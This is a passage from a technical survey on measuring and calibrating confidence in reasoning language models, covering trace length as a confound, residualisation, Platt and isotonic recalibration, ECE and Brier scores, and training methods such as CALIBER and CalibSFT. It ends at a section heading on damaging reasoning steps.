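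Mean token entropy is a much weaker measure of difficulty. Other measures of token certainty may do better, since Zhou and colleagues found that the logit gap ranks questions by difficulty more accurately than entropy. The difficulty measure is also noisy. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.849 on E2H-AMC but only 0.519 on HARP.

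A difficulty signal can help decide which questions to send to a stronger model. The stronger model often fails on the hardest questions too, so they are not the best ones to send. In one comparison, GPT-5.4 beat the average of two smaller models by 46 percentage points on hard questions and by 33 on the hardest, but did 6 points worse on the easiest. Bao and colleagues therefore sent only questions with intermediate consistency across rewordings. On 280 test questions, this beat the best alternative by 4.4 points in one setting and by less than one point in the other three. Choosing questions at random was the best alternative in three of the four settings, so routing by length or token entropy did no better than chance in those three.

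### An audit of the lowest-window score

DeepConf, the method in *Deep Think with Confidence*, scores a trace by its lowest-confidence window, typically 2,048 tokens long. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested whether this score contains any information beyond the trace's length. The test used 8,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 16 for each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems.

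The AUROCs compare traces for the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems don't affect them. They exclude traces that reached the limit of 8,192 tokens without an answer. Such traces count as wrong and are the longest by construction, so including them would make length look more predictive. Only 31 MATH-500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both right and wrong answers to compare.

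To separate confidence from length, Mallappa residualised the score by fitting a line that predicts it from the logarithm of trace length, then subtracting the predicted score from the actual one. Suppose the line predicts 14 for a trace of 4,000 tokens and 13 for one of 8,000. A 4,000-token trace that scores 13.8 has a residual of −0.2, while an 8,000-token trace that scores 13.3 has a residual of +0.3. The shorter trace has the higher score, but the longer trace's score indicates more confidence than expected for its length.

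| Within-question AUROC | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone, shorter ranked higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length alone outperformed the confidence score on MATH-500 and about equaled it on GSM8K. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score was at chance on both. The 95% intervals are 0.372 to 0.607 on MATH-500 and 0.463 to 0.575 on GSM8K, so the MATH-500 result does not rule out a modest remaining signal.

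Filtering traces by confidence before a vote did not consistently improve accuracy. On MATH-500, the unfiltered vote was right on 92.0% of problems and at least one of the 16 traces was right on 92.5%, so a perfect filter would have gained only one problem out of 200. On GSM8K, the corresponding figures were 91.0% and 98.0%, but filtering gave between 87.7% and 93.3%, depending on the confidence score and the share of traces kept.

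Stopping low-confidence traces early was no better than sampling fewer traces. At half the full token count on MATH-500, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for the best stopping rule. On GSM8K, the methods had nearly the same accuracy.

These results may not apply to DeepConf's original setting, which used much larger models and harder problems. Still, they make a gain from filtering by lowest window confidence hard to interpret without a comparison to filtering by length.

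### Why the minimum falls as a trace gets longer

A longer trace has more windows, so its minimum tends to be lower. Similarly, one roll of a die averages 3.5, the lower of two rolls averages 2.5, and the lowest of three averages 2.0.

Averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't prevent this, because confidence drifts slowly, with long stretches above or below its usual level, and the average keeps most of that drift. If the tokens' confidence values were unrelated to each other, the average would vary about 45 times less than a single token's value (the square root of 2,048), and the minimum would barely fall.

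Mallappa tested this within single traces, so that differences between traces could not affect the result. As the scored prefix grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest window confidence fell by 0.74 on MATH-500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Shuffling the tokens, which destroys the drift but keeps the confidence values, reduced the fall to 0.15. In artificial signals with the same pattern of drift but otherwise random timing, the lowest window confidence fell by 1.10 and 0.75, respectively. Slow drift is therefore enough to produce the fall, without any decline in reasoning quality.

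The whole-trace average avoids this problem on MATH-500. Its rank correlation with length among correct traces was only −0.08, compared with −0.50 for the minimum. On GSM8K the average also had a correlation of −0.50 with length. The average and the minimum are mostly the same on that benchmark, because 75% of the answered traces were shorter than one window.

Length did not explain all of the correlation. Confidence fluctuated slightly more from token to token in wrong traces than in correct ones. A score based on this fast fluctuation had an AUROC of 0.554 on MATH-500 and 0.549 on GSM8K after Mallappa removed the effect of length, though the GSM8K interval just included chance. A trained combination of slow and fast fluctuations reached 0.601 on GSM8K, clearly above chance, but only 0.509 on MATH-500. Combining the fast-fluctuation score with length predicted correctness no better than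 length alone.

### Trace length as a predictor in its own right

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested length on ten datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions about medicine, science and general knowledge. Each model answered each question once. Length had average AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.76 for four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, depending on the model and prompt, and 0.57 to 0.63 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the ordinary model used for comparison. Althoubi summarises their results as 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for ordinary ones.

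Verbalised confidence did about as well as length. Putting the two on a common scale and adding them gave the best result in 110 of 120 combinations of 32B reasoning model, prompt and dataset, so each must contain some information the other lacks.

The same study suggests that much of the predictive value of summed log-probabilities comes from length. For OpenThinker2-32B, the summed log-probability of the response had an average AUROC of 0.744, compared with 0.728 for length alone. For Skywork-OR1-32B, the figures were 0.711 and 0.693. If this also holds on mathematics, the summed reasoning likelihood in PiCSAR may add little to a token count when comparing questions.

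Results from the three studies of length differ partly because they make different comparisons.

| Study | Questions | Responses compared | Length AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devic and colleagues, 32B reasoning models | Mostly knowledge, multiple choice | Different questions | 0.65 to 0.76 (averages) |
| Althoubi, eight models | Open-ended mathematics | Mostly different questions | 0.757 to 0.965 |
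| Althoubi, eight models | Multiple choice | Mostly different questions | 0.521 to 0.798 |
| Mallappa, one 1.5B reasoning model | MATH-500 and GSM8K | Same question | 0.715 and 0.636 |

Longer traces sometimes accompany better results. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), models extracted cause-and-effect relationships from documents, and most scored slightly higher when their traces were longer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest quarter. The task requires finding many items, so being thorough may improve the score.

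### Whether reasoning training makes length informative

Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes a useful confidence signal only after reasoning training. They also consider two other explanations for the correlation, difficulty and a quirk of the training algorithm.

Length still predicted correctness better than chance when questions were grouped by difficulty. The test used 10,000 mathematics questions whose difficulty level GPT-4o had rated, and the result held within each level. This only partly controls for difficulty, because questions at the same level can differ a good deal in how hard they are for a particular model.

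GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, divides each response's contribution to the update by its length. This weakens the penalty per token for long wrong responses, which could teach a model to write more when it is wrong. When Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with a version that drops the division, so the division is not necessary for the increase. Both increases are too small to explain the results for the 32B models. All four of those models learned directly or indirectly from DeepSeek R1's traces, and they may have inherited R1's tendency to write more on questions it gets wrong.

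Althoubi disputes that reasoning training is necessary. On MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for the four models with reasoning on and 0.878 for the four with it off or absent. Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, had the highest value, 0.929. Althoubi proposes that the two studies differ because responses to multiple-choice questions vary little in length, while open-ended mathematics problems produce both very short and very long solutions.

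Answer format is consistent with the averages but not with every individual result. Devic and colleagues' highest AUROC, 0.851, was on TriviaQA, which has free-form answers but no mathematics. Length reached 0.829 on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, above the top of Althoubi's multiple-choice range. The amount of extra writing that hard questions require may matter more than answer format.

Reasoning training could also help length predict correctness on some tasks without being necessary on others. Subtracting the drops that Althoubi reports from the MATH-500 values gives an AUROC for length on the other four benchmarks combined of 0.736 to 0.778 for the models with reasoning on and 0.709 to 0.727 for the others. The gap is small, but the ranges do not overlap. Neither study tested this directly by giving Devic and colleagues' ordinary models open-ended mathematics.

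### Hedging words

Devic and colleagues also counted how often six words, including "maybe", "perhaps" and "however", appeared in each trace. For the 32B reasoning models, this count predicted correctness about as well as trace length did, with average AUROCs within 0.02 of each other. Longer traces contain more words of every kind, so a high count may reflect length rather than doubt.

Althoubi's hedging count for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after residualising on length. Dividing the count by length instead gave an AUROC of 0.611. Most of the count's predictive value therefore comes from length, but the rate of hedging may still contain a weak signal.

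Two other studies suggest that hedging weakly signals a wrong answer. Mallappa counted words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" in traces from problems that had both right and wrong answers. On MATH-500, wrong traces had 6.7 of these words per thousand tokens and correct ones had 5.8. On GSM8K, the rates were 7.7 and 6.9. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) used a regression that controlled for trace length, model and question. It also found more frequent hedging in wrong traces on one of two sets of tasks, but no clear difference on the other.

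*SELFDOUBT* compares the amount of hedging with the amount of explicit self-checking. If both grow with length, their ratio should depend on length less than a raw count does.

### When the grader is biased by length

A grader whose mistakes depend on length can make length look like a good signal. In Althoubi's account of *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, token count looked competitive when the grader measured overlap with a reference text, but ranked last when the grader was insensitive to length.

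Responses without an extractable answer can make length seem more predictive of correctness, even when the grader checks only the final answer. For Qwen3-8B on AIME, they made up 7.8% of all responses and 28% of those that Althoubi counted as wrong. Most of them probably ran out of tokens. If the AUROCs include them, they partly reflect how well length detects unfinished traces. This can't explain the high AUROC for Gemma-3-27B on MATH-500, where fewer than 1% of the wrong responses had no answer.

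Devic and colleagues limited most responses to 4,096 tokens, which raises the same concern about truncation. When they doubled the limit and also switched to random sampling, the average AUROC of length fell only from 0.735 to 0.728 for OpenThinker2-32B and from 0.720 to 0.693 for Skywork-OR1-32B. Truncation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason length was predictive.

### What residualising and matching can miss

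Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found that length biases even length-normalised scores, and proposed correcting them by residualising on length. Their correction assumes that confidence changes linearly with length. If confidence instead drops quickly over the first few thousand tokens and then levels off, the correction will leave part of the length effect in the residuals. Althoubi residualises ranks instead, which only requires confidence to consistently rise or consistently fall with length.

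Controlling for trace length does not control for difficulty. A model can produce traces of the same length for two questions even though one is much harder, and its confidence and accuracy may still be lower on the harder one.

Residualising the confidence score on length can also discard real information about errors, because an early mistake may make a trace both longer and less confident. Mallappa's result therefore shows only that lowest window confidence added nothing detectable to length, and confidence may still be related to errors.

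Residualising on length can also mislead when many responses have the same score. Althoubi's hedging count for Gemma-3-12B had an AUROC of 0.467, which fell to 0.148 after residualising. This drop is more likely to come from ties than from hedging strongly predicting correct answers once length is held constant. Many of this model's responses probably contain the same small number of hedging words. If two responses contain none, the longer one falls further below the count predicted from its length, so the correction makes it look more confident. Tied responses are then ranked by length, with the longest ranked most confident. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model on MATH-500, so reversing that ranking completely would give 0.107, which is close to 0.148.

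Matching compares only responses that are alike in length or difficulty, so it doesn't require fitting a line. But difficulty can still create a correlation within a group that is too broad, such as a "level 5" group containing some questions the model gets right 95% of the time and others it gets right 60% of the time. Comparing responses to the same question matches difficulty exactly, but the attempts can still differ in other ways. Matching on length as well would quickly shrink the sample, and Mallappa had only 31 usable MATH-500 problems before any matching on length.

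Both methods also rely on traces whose length the model determined. *U-Space* (2026) changed the length by adding text that should not affect the model's certainty, while keeping the question and answer fixed. The uncertainty scores still changed, in opposite directions depending on how they combined the tokens. Length can therefore affect a score directly, even when difficulty and correctness stay the same.

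## Turning a score into a calibrated probability

A confidence score can rank responses well without giving a usable estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. Getting that estimate requires questions with known answers. Developers can use them to convert a finished model's scores into probabilities, or to train the model to state better-calibrated probabilities itself.

### Why a likelihood is not a chance of being right

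A trace's likelihood shrinks with every token, so a trace of 1,000 tokens with a log-probability of −0.1 each has a likelihood of e⁻¹⁰⁰, however reliable its answer is. Exponentiating the average log-probability per token gives e⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.90. This reflects only how predictable a typical token was, although it looks like a plausible confidence in the answer.

Part of the difficulty is that many different traces can lead to the same answer. Li and colleagues write the model's probability for an answer as a sum over all possible traces:

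p(y|x) = Σᵣ p(y|r,x) · p(r|x)

The number of possible traces grows exponentially with length, so nobody can compute this sum exactly, but the share of sampled responses that give the answer y estimates it. Even the exact sum would only measure how often the model gives that answer. If a model answers "20" to "What is 2 + 3 × 4?" nine times out of ten, the sum for 20 is 0.9, even though the correct answer is 14.

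### Fitting a mapping on labelled examples

The usual remedy is recalibration, which fits a function from scores to probabilities on responses that someone has already marked right or wrong. Logistic fitting, also called Platt scaling, uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

probability = 1/(1 + e^−(a·score + b))

Suppose the labelled examples give a = 0.8 and b = −13.6 for the average logit gap. Scores of 16, 17 and 18 then become probabilities of 31%, 50% and 69%.

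Isotonic fitting assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. If four equally sized groups of responses, from lowest to highest score, are right 20%, 50%, 40% and 80% of the time, the middle two are in the wrong order. The method merges them and assigns 20%, 45%, 45% and 80%. It can fit any rising shape but needs more labelled examples than a logistic curve, because with few examples it will fit noise.

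Temperature scaling divides the model's logits by a number T, the temperature, which is chosen to fit the labelled examples. A T above 1 flattens the model's probability distribution, which reduces overconfidence. The method suits multiple-choice questions, where the distribution covers a handful of option letters.

A strictly increasing mapping, such as a logistic curve with positive a, keeps the scores in order and so leaves AUROC unchanged. Isotonic fitting can create ties, as in the merged groups, and these ties may change AUROC slightly.

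Temperature scaling can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence when there are more than two options. Suppose the option probabilities are 0.61, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13 for one question, and 0.60, 0.40, 0 and 0 for another. With T = 2, the top probability falls to 0.42 for the first question and 0.55 for the second, so the second answer now looks more certain.

### Two measures of calibration

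Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups responses into bins of similar confidence. In each bin it takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy, and then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the responses:

ECE = Σ (n_bin/n) · |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score has no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

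Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − c)²

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Suppose a model gives ten answers. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to five of them, three of which are right, and 0.5 to the other five, two of which are right. The ECE is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.20. For the Brier score, each right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01, each wrong answer at 0.9 adds 0.81, and each answer at 0.5 adds 0.25. The total is 2.90, and dividing by ten gives 0.29.

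The table compares these statements with two alternatives for the same ten answers.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5, as above | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.4, after recalibration | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

Always stating the average accuracy gives a perfect ECE but no discrimination. It also gives a better Brier score than the original statements, although the Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. Recalibration keeps the AUROC of 0.60 and has the best Brier score, but only by a small margin, because the underlying score separates right answers from wrong ones so weakly. Its ECE is zero here because the mapping was fitted and tested on the same ten answers, so a fair test needs new questions.

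Real models can end up in the second row. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model in several ways to state its confidence on mathematics problems. One version had an ECE of 0.023, among the lowest in the study, but an AUROC of 0.508. Its accuracy was 82.8%, so always stating 0.828 would give a Brier score of 0.142. The model scored 0.143, so its stated confidence gave little information beyond its average accuracy.

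### How far off raw token probabilities are

Li and colleagues measured ECE for token probabilities without fitting any mapping. These are their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with ECE in percentage points.

| Score | ECE, GSM8K | ECE, MATH | AUROC, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens, averaged | 47.6 | 48.6 | 0.824 |
| Answer tokens, multiplied | 41.0 | 44.9 | 0.814 |
| Whole response, averaged | 41.6 | 39.6 | 0.373 |
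| Whole response, multiplied | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.337 |
| Verbalised confidence | 37.7 | 36.8 | 0.474 |
| Agreement among five samples | 11.4 | 22.0 | 0.655 |

By design, half of the responses in each sample were correct, so a score that was always 1 or always 0 would have an ECE of 50 points. The averaged answer probability is close to 1, as expected from a saturated answer likelihood, and the product over the whole response is at 0.

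The balanced samples also make the answer probabilities look worse than they would in use. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same near-certain scores would have an ECE of about 10 points, but they would still not help identify which answers to doubt.

On MATH, the answer probabilities have one of the highest ECEs in the table but also the highest AUROC. This is easy to repair, since a fitted mapping would correct the scale and keep the ranking. The whole-response scores are harder to use. They tended to rank wrong answers above right ones on MATH, but their AUROCs on GSM8K were above 0.5. A logistic curve fitted on GSM8K would slope upwards, so on MATH it would give higher probabilities to the answers more likely to be wrong. Li and colleagues' cap on output length may have contributed to the reversal.

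Agreement had by far the lowest ECE in the table on both benchmarks, probably because it estimates how often the model gives an answer instead of how predictable its text is. One variant of the attention-based score that Li and colleagues propose was about as well calibrated as agreement on MATH, with an ECE of 20.9 points, but less well calibrated on GSM8K, with an ECE of 19.8. This variant needs only one full response.

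### When the mapping moves to another model

A mapping from scores to probabilities can fail on new questions even if the score separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Suppose a high score triples the odds that an answer is right. On a benchmark with 80% accuracy, the odds go from 4 to 12, which is a probability of 92%. On a harder benchmark with 40% accuracy, they go from 0.67 to 2, or 67%. A mapping fitted on the easier benchmark would give 92% in both cases.

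Althoubi tested this kind of transfer with the six-signal combination described earlier. For each of three model families, Althoubi fitted the combination on MATH-500 and applied it to all three families on the other four benchmarks. Each cell gives ECE first and AUROC second.

| Fitted on | Applied to Gemma 3 | Applied to Olmo 3 | Applied to Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.148 / 0.819 | 0.343 / 0.837 | 0.142 / 0.728 |
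| Olmo 3 | 0.264 / 0.813 | 0.097 / 0.870 | 0.152 / 0.843 |
| Qwen3 | 0.189 / 0.806 | 0.097 / 0.864 | 0.099 / 0.843 |

On Olmo, the combination fitted on Gemma had an ECE of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for the one fitted on Olmo. Its AUROC was only slightly lower (0.837 versus 0.870), so it ranked answers almost as well. A user who chose a threshold on Gemma to guarantee 90% accuracy could get a very different accuracy on Olmo.

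This was the worst of the six transfers. The Qwen3 combination was as well calibrated on Olmo as Olmo's own combination, and the Gemma combination's ranking worsened more than its calibration when it was applied to Qwen3. Trace length may explain some of the pattern. Gemma's responses are short and Olmo's reasoning traces are long, so a rule that assigns low confidence to long Gemma responses could rate nearly every Olmo response too low.

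Staying within one family doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Althoubi reports an ECE of 0.356 for Gemma-3-27B on GPQA-Diamond. It is safest to fit the mapping on labelled questions that resemble the ones the system will receive, using the same model and settings.

### Verbalised confidence and longer reasoning

The leading commercial models mostly don't provide log-probabilities, so users often have to ask the model how confident it is. The answer is already a percentage, but it still needs to be checked against the model's accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that small non-reasoning models stated confidences 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

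*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2026) studied four reasoning models from around the start of 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They were well calibrated on two older benchmarks where their accuracy was high, but poorly calibrated on harder ones, especially SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts.

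Across the five benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.69 for Claude and −1 for Gemini. A negative correlation is what one would expect from models that nearly always say they are confident. For example, a model that always states 90% has an ECE of 40 points at 50% accuracy and 5 points at 85%. Li and colleagues instead found that more accurate models had higher ECEs when confidence was measured with their attention-based score. But their samples had equal numbers of right and wrong answers for every model, so a model's higher accuracy could not lower its ECE.

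Mei and colleagues then varied the amount of reasoning in Claude and o3-mini. On GPQA, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly while ECE rose much more, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers. Averaged over all five benchmarks, deeper reasoning improved calibration. The abstract's claim that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning" holds mainly where extra reasoning adds little accuracy.

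In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) got a more favourable result from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 270 factual and mathematical questions. They controlled the length of the reasoning trace by cutting it off at a token limit, or by adding "Wait" when the model was about to stop early. The AUROC of verbalised confidence was 0.56 with no reasoning, 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, and 0.85 with about 3,400 tokens.

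Higher accuracy cannot fully explain the rise in AUROC. On factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53%, while AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. That is close to the 0.89 from the entropy of ten sampled answers, which used a similar number of tokens in total.

Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden estimate of its uncertainty and has to explore possible answers in writing to form one. As evidence, they gave its traces to GPT-4o-mini and measured how uncertain that model was about the answer. GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty predicted errors almost as well as DeepSeek's stated confidence (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851), so the trace contains enough information to produce a similar score. This doesn't rule out a hidden estimate that DeepSeek fails to put into words, and trained probes can often predict correctness before a model has written anything.

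### What stated confidence predicts best

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to answer a question and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again, along with any reasoning trace, and chose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the rating predicted this choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was correct.

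The four reasoning models were Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B. Across four benchmarks, the rating predicted whether a model would withhold its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct in 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations, and the median difference in AUROC was 0.16. The choice to withhold was still somewhat informative about correctness, since the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every combination.

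This gap could arise even if the rating were simply an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 70%, the rating perfectly predicts whether the model answers, however poorly it predicts whether the answer is correct. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that answer log-probabilities could explain. In four non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted whether the model answered (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether it was correct (0.49), which is good evidence that the rating contains something other than an estimate of correctness.

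The evidence is weaker for reasoning models because the answer log-probability is a poor measure of the model's own estimate that its answer is correct. In four of the seven combinations where both were available, verbalised confidence predicted correctness better than the log-probability did. Removing the log-probability may therefore leave much of that estimate in the rating.

### How the findings fit together

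Studies disagree about longer reasoning partly because they measure different things. Podolak and Verma compare no reasoning with some reasoning and measure discrimination, while Mei and colleagues compare some reasoning with more and measure calibration. A score can improve on either measure and remain poor on the other.

In Podolak and Verma's results, the model was right 63% of the time after a few hundred tokens of reasoning. It stated about 95% confidence for right answers and 80% for wrong ones, so its average confidence was about 89%, or 26 points too high, even though the AUROC was 0.80. Recalibration would be useful here because the ranking is already fairly good.

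Kumaran's result may explain why the effect of reasoning varies by task. If stated confidence partly reflects how firmly a model has settled on its answer, reasoning will make that confidence more informative when it leads the model to settle more firmly on right answers than on wrong ones. This is plausible in mathematics, where a wrong approach may lead to a contradiction. A model trying to recall an obscure date has fewer ways to discover a mistake, so longer reasoning may just make it more confident in a guess.

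Podolak and Verma did find better discrimination on factual questions, but they mixed easy trivia with SimpleQA, so some of the improvement may come from telling easy questions from hard ones. None of the three studies tests this directly.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately, instead of correcting the stated numbers afterwards. In CALIBER, a method by Finlay and colleagues, the model states its chance of solving the problem before it starts reasoning, then states the chance that its particular answer is correct after it has answered.

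The estimate made before reasoning and the one made after answering have different training targets. If six of eight sampled responses to a problem are right, the target before reasoning is 0.75 for all eight, while the target after answering is 1 for each right response and 0 for each wrong one. The reward for each estimate is 1 minus its squared distance from the target, and the model also gets a reward for being right.

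Finlay and colleagues compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods, training them all on the same 30,000 mathematics problems. For CALIBER, they evaluated the later estimate. These are the results on 1,000 new problems.

| When the model states confidence | Training target | 7B: ECE / AUROC | 30B: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| After answering | None, reward for accuracy only | 0.211 / 0.502 | 0.162 / 0.528 |
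| After answering | Whether this answer is right | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.029 / 0.807 |
| After answering | Success rate on the problem | 0.079 / 0.793 | 0.039 / 0.787 |
| After answering | Half of each | 0.059 / 0.780 | 0.027 / 0.811 |
| Before reasoning | Success rate on the problem | 0.070 / 0.681 | 0.023 / 0.508 |
| Both (CALIBER) | A separate target for each | 0.028 / 0.806 | 0.022 / 0.797 |

CALIBER clearly did best for the 7B model, but at 30B several methods were about equally good. The absolute figures are probably a little too favorable for every method, because Finlay and colleagues used the same 1,000 problems to choose which stage of training to report.

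CALIBER's advantage was clearer on other kinds of question. For the 30B model on GPQA-Diamond, its ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.090 for the best single-estimate method. Swapping the two training targets raised CALIBER's ECE to 0.143, which suggests that it matters to match each target to the information available at that point. SimpleQA remained difficult, with accuracy of about 5% and a CALIBER ECE of 0.296 for the 7B model and 0.399 for the 30B model.

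On these other benchmarks, reasoning raised the 7B model's stated confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. These changes are small, so much of its confidence seems to depend on the question. The AUROCs pool different questions, so they don't show whether the estimate made after reasoning would help pick the best of several attempts at the same question.

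### Giving reinforcement learning a wider range to start from

Training can also fail because the model almost never states low confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled responses from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any confidence training. Each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses, and also stated high confidence in wrong answers.

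Reinforcement learning can only reward values that the model actually tries. For a fixed set of possible values, the strength of the update towards value i is

πᵢ · (uᵢ − J)

where πᵢ is the probability of stating that value, uᵢ is its expected reward and J is the average reward. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right and states either 0.95 or 0.3. If it states 0.3 in one response out of ten, the update towards 0.3 is about 90 times as strong as when it does so in one out of a thousand.

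Training Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC. The model shifted its confidence between a few high values without learning which answers were more likely to be correct. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The CalibSFT method adds a stage of ordinary supervised training before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). With a success rate of 40%, right responses get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. The targets therefore separate right responses from wrong ones while still averaging 0.4, the success rate, over all the responses.

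The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61% of the original targets were exactly 0 or 1. The model learns confidence from all of these responses but reasoning only from the correct ones.

Wang and colleagues added this stage to five reinforcement learning methods for Qwen3-8B and tested them on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others. For all five methods, it lowered average ECE and raised average AUROC on both groups of benchmarks. The table shows the averages for RLCR, which rewards a match between stated confidence and the correctness of the answer. ECE is in percentage points.

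| Training | Mathematics: ECE / AUROC | Other tasks: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 / 0.719 | 46.9 / 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 14.2 / 0.799 | 25.5 / 0.612 |
| RLCR alone | 14.5 / 0.824 | 31.2 / 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 8.6 / 0.863 | 18.2 / 0.713 |

On the other tasks, CalibSFT alone brought the model's average confidence closer to its accuracy, nearly halving ECE, but worsened discrimination, the ranking of answers by confidence. Adding reinforcement learning repaired the ranking, but ECE was still 18 points, which is too high for a user who needs accurate stated probabilities outside mathematics.

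A smaller experiment also suggests that variety in the training targets matters. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on agreement among ten samples. The planned version filtered out low-confidence examples and failed because the remaining targets were nearly all alike. A version without the filter reached an AUROC of 0.774 on new TriviaQA questions, though its stated confidence was close to a yes-or-no judgement. The experiment used only one model and one random seed.

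### What trained confidence tracks on unfamiliar questions

Good calibration after training doesn't show that a model has learned to detect its errors. To investigate what models learn instead, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. A probe and a small set of added weights produced each prediction before the model answered, and the models answered without a reasoning trace.

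For each question, accuracy was the probability the model gave to the correct option. Consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities were:

consistency = 1 − entropy/log(number of options)

Accuracy and consistency can differ sharply. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 1% but its consistency is 88%.

Before training, the models' verbalised confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on topics held out of training. The trained prediction had a correlation of 0.73. This difference can't be attributed to training alone, because the trained prediction came from a probe instead of verbalised confidence, but the prediction was clearly informative.

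It was less clear whether the prediction measured accuracy or consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B on held-out medical topics, the prediction correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), although it was trained to predict accuracy. The prediction never fell below the 25% expected from guessing, even on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On held-out arithmetic, which resembled the training questions more closely, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

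Yax and colleagues found that, in most of the models, predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data and consistency on more distant ones. The ability to track consistency appeared early in training and carried over to other datasets, while the ability to track accuracy developed later and remained limited to questions close to the training data.

Consistency is a reasonable substitute when a model is usually right, because its consistent answers are then mostly correct. It fails on errors the model makes every time. Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike suggests that such errors could matter more in reasoning models, but Yax and colleagues did not test models with their reasoning turned on. A developer who trains confidence in one field and uses it in another would especially need to check the questions the model consistently gets wrong, since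 an average measure such as ECE can hide them among many consistent right answers.

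## Whether confidence scores respond to the logic between steps

Even if likely traces tend to end in correct answers, their likelihood may not reflect good reasoning. In PiCSAR, Ong and colleagues interpret log p(r|x) as the plausibility of the reasoning path, but a trace can also be likely because its phrases are familiar or it consists mostly of routine arithmetic. A score that depended only on such features could still correlate with correctness, but it would rate a valid argument no higher than a fluent one whose steps do not follow from each other.

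Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested whether confidence scores respond to the logic between steps. They scored a set of responses, damaged the links between the steps, scored the responses again and checked whether best-of-N selection got worse. Accuracy fell so little that they concluded the scores mainly measure fluency, meaning how natural each sentence looks by itself. They state this conclusion more strongly in their abstract than their tables support.

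### Six kinds of damage

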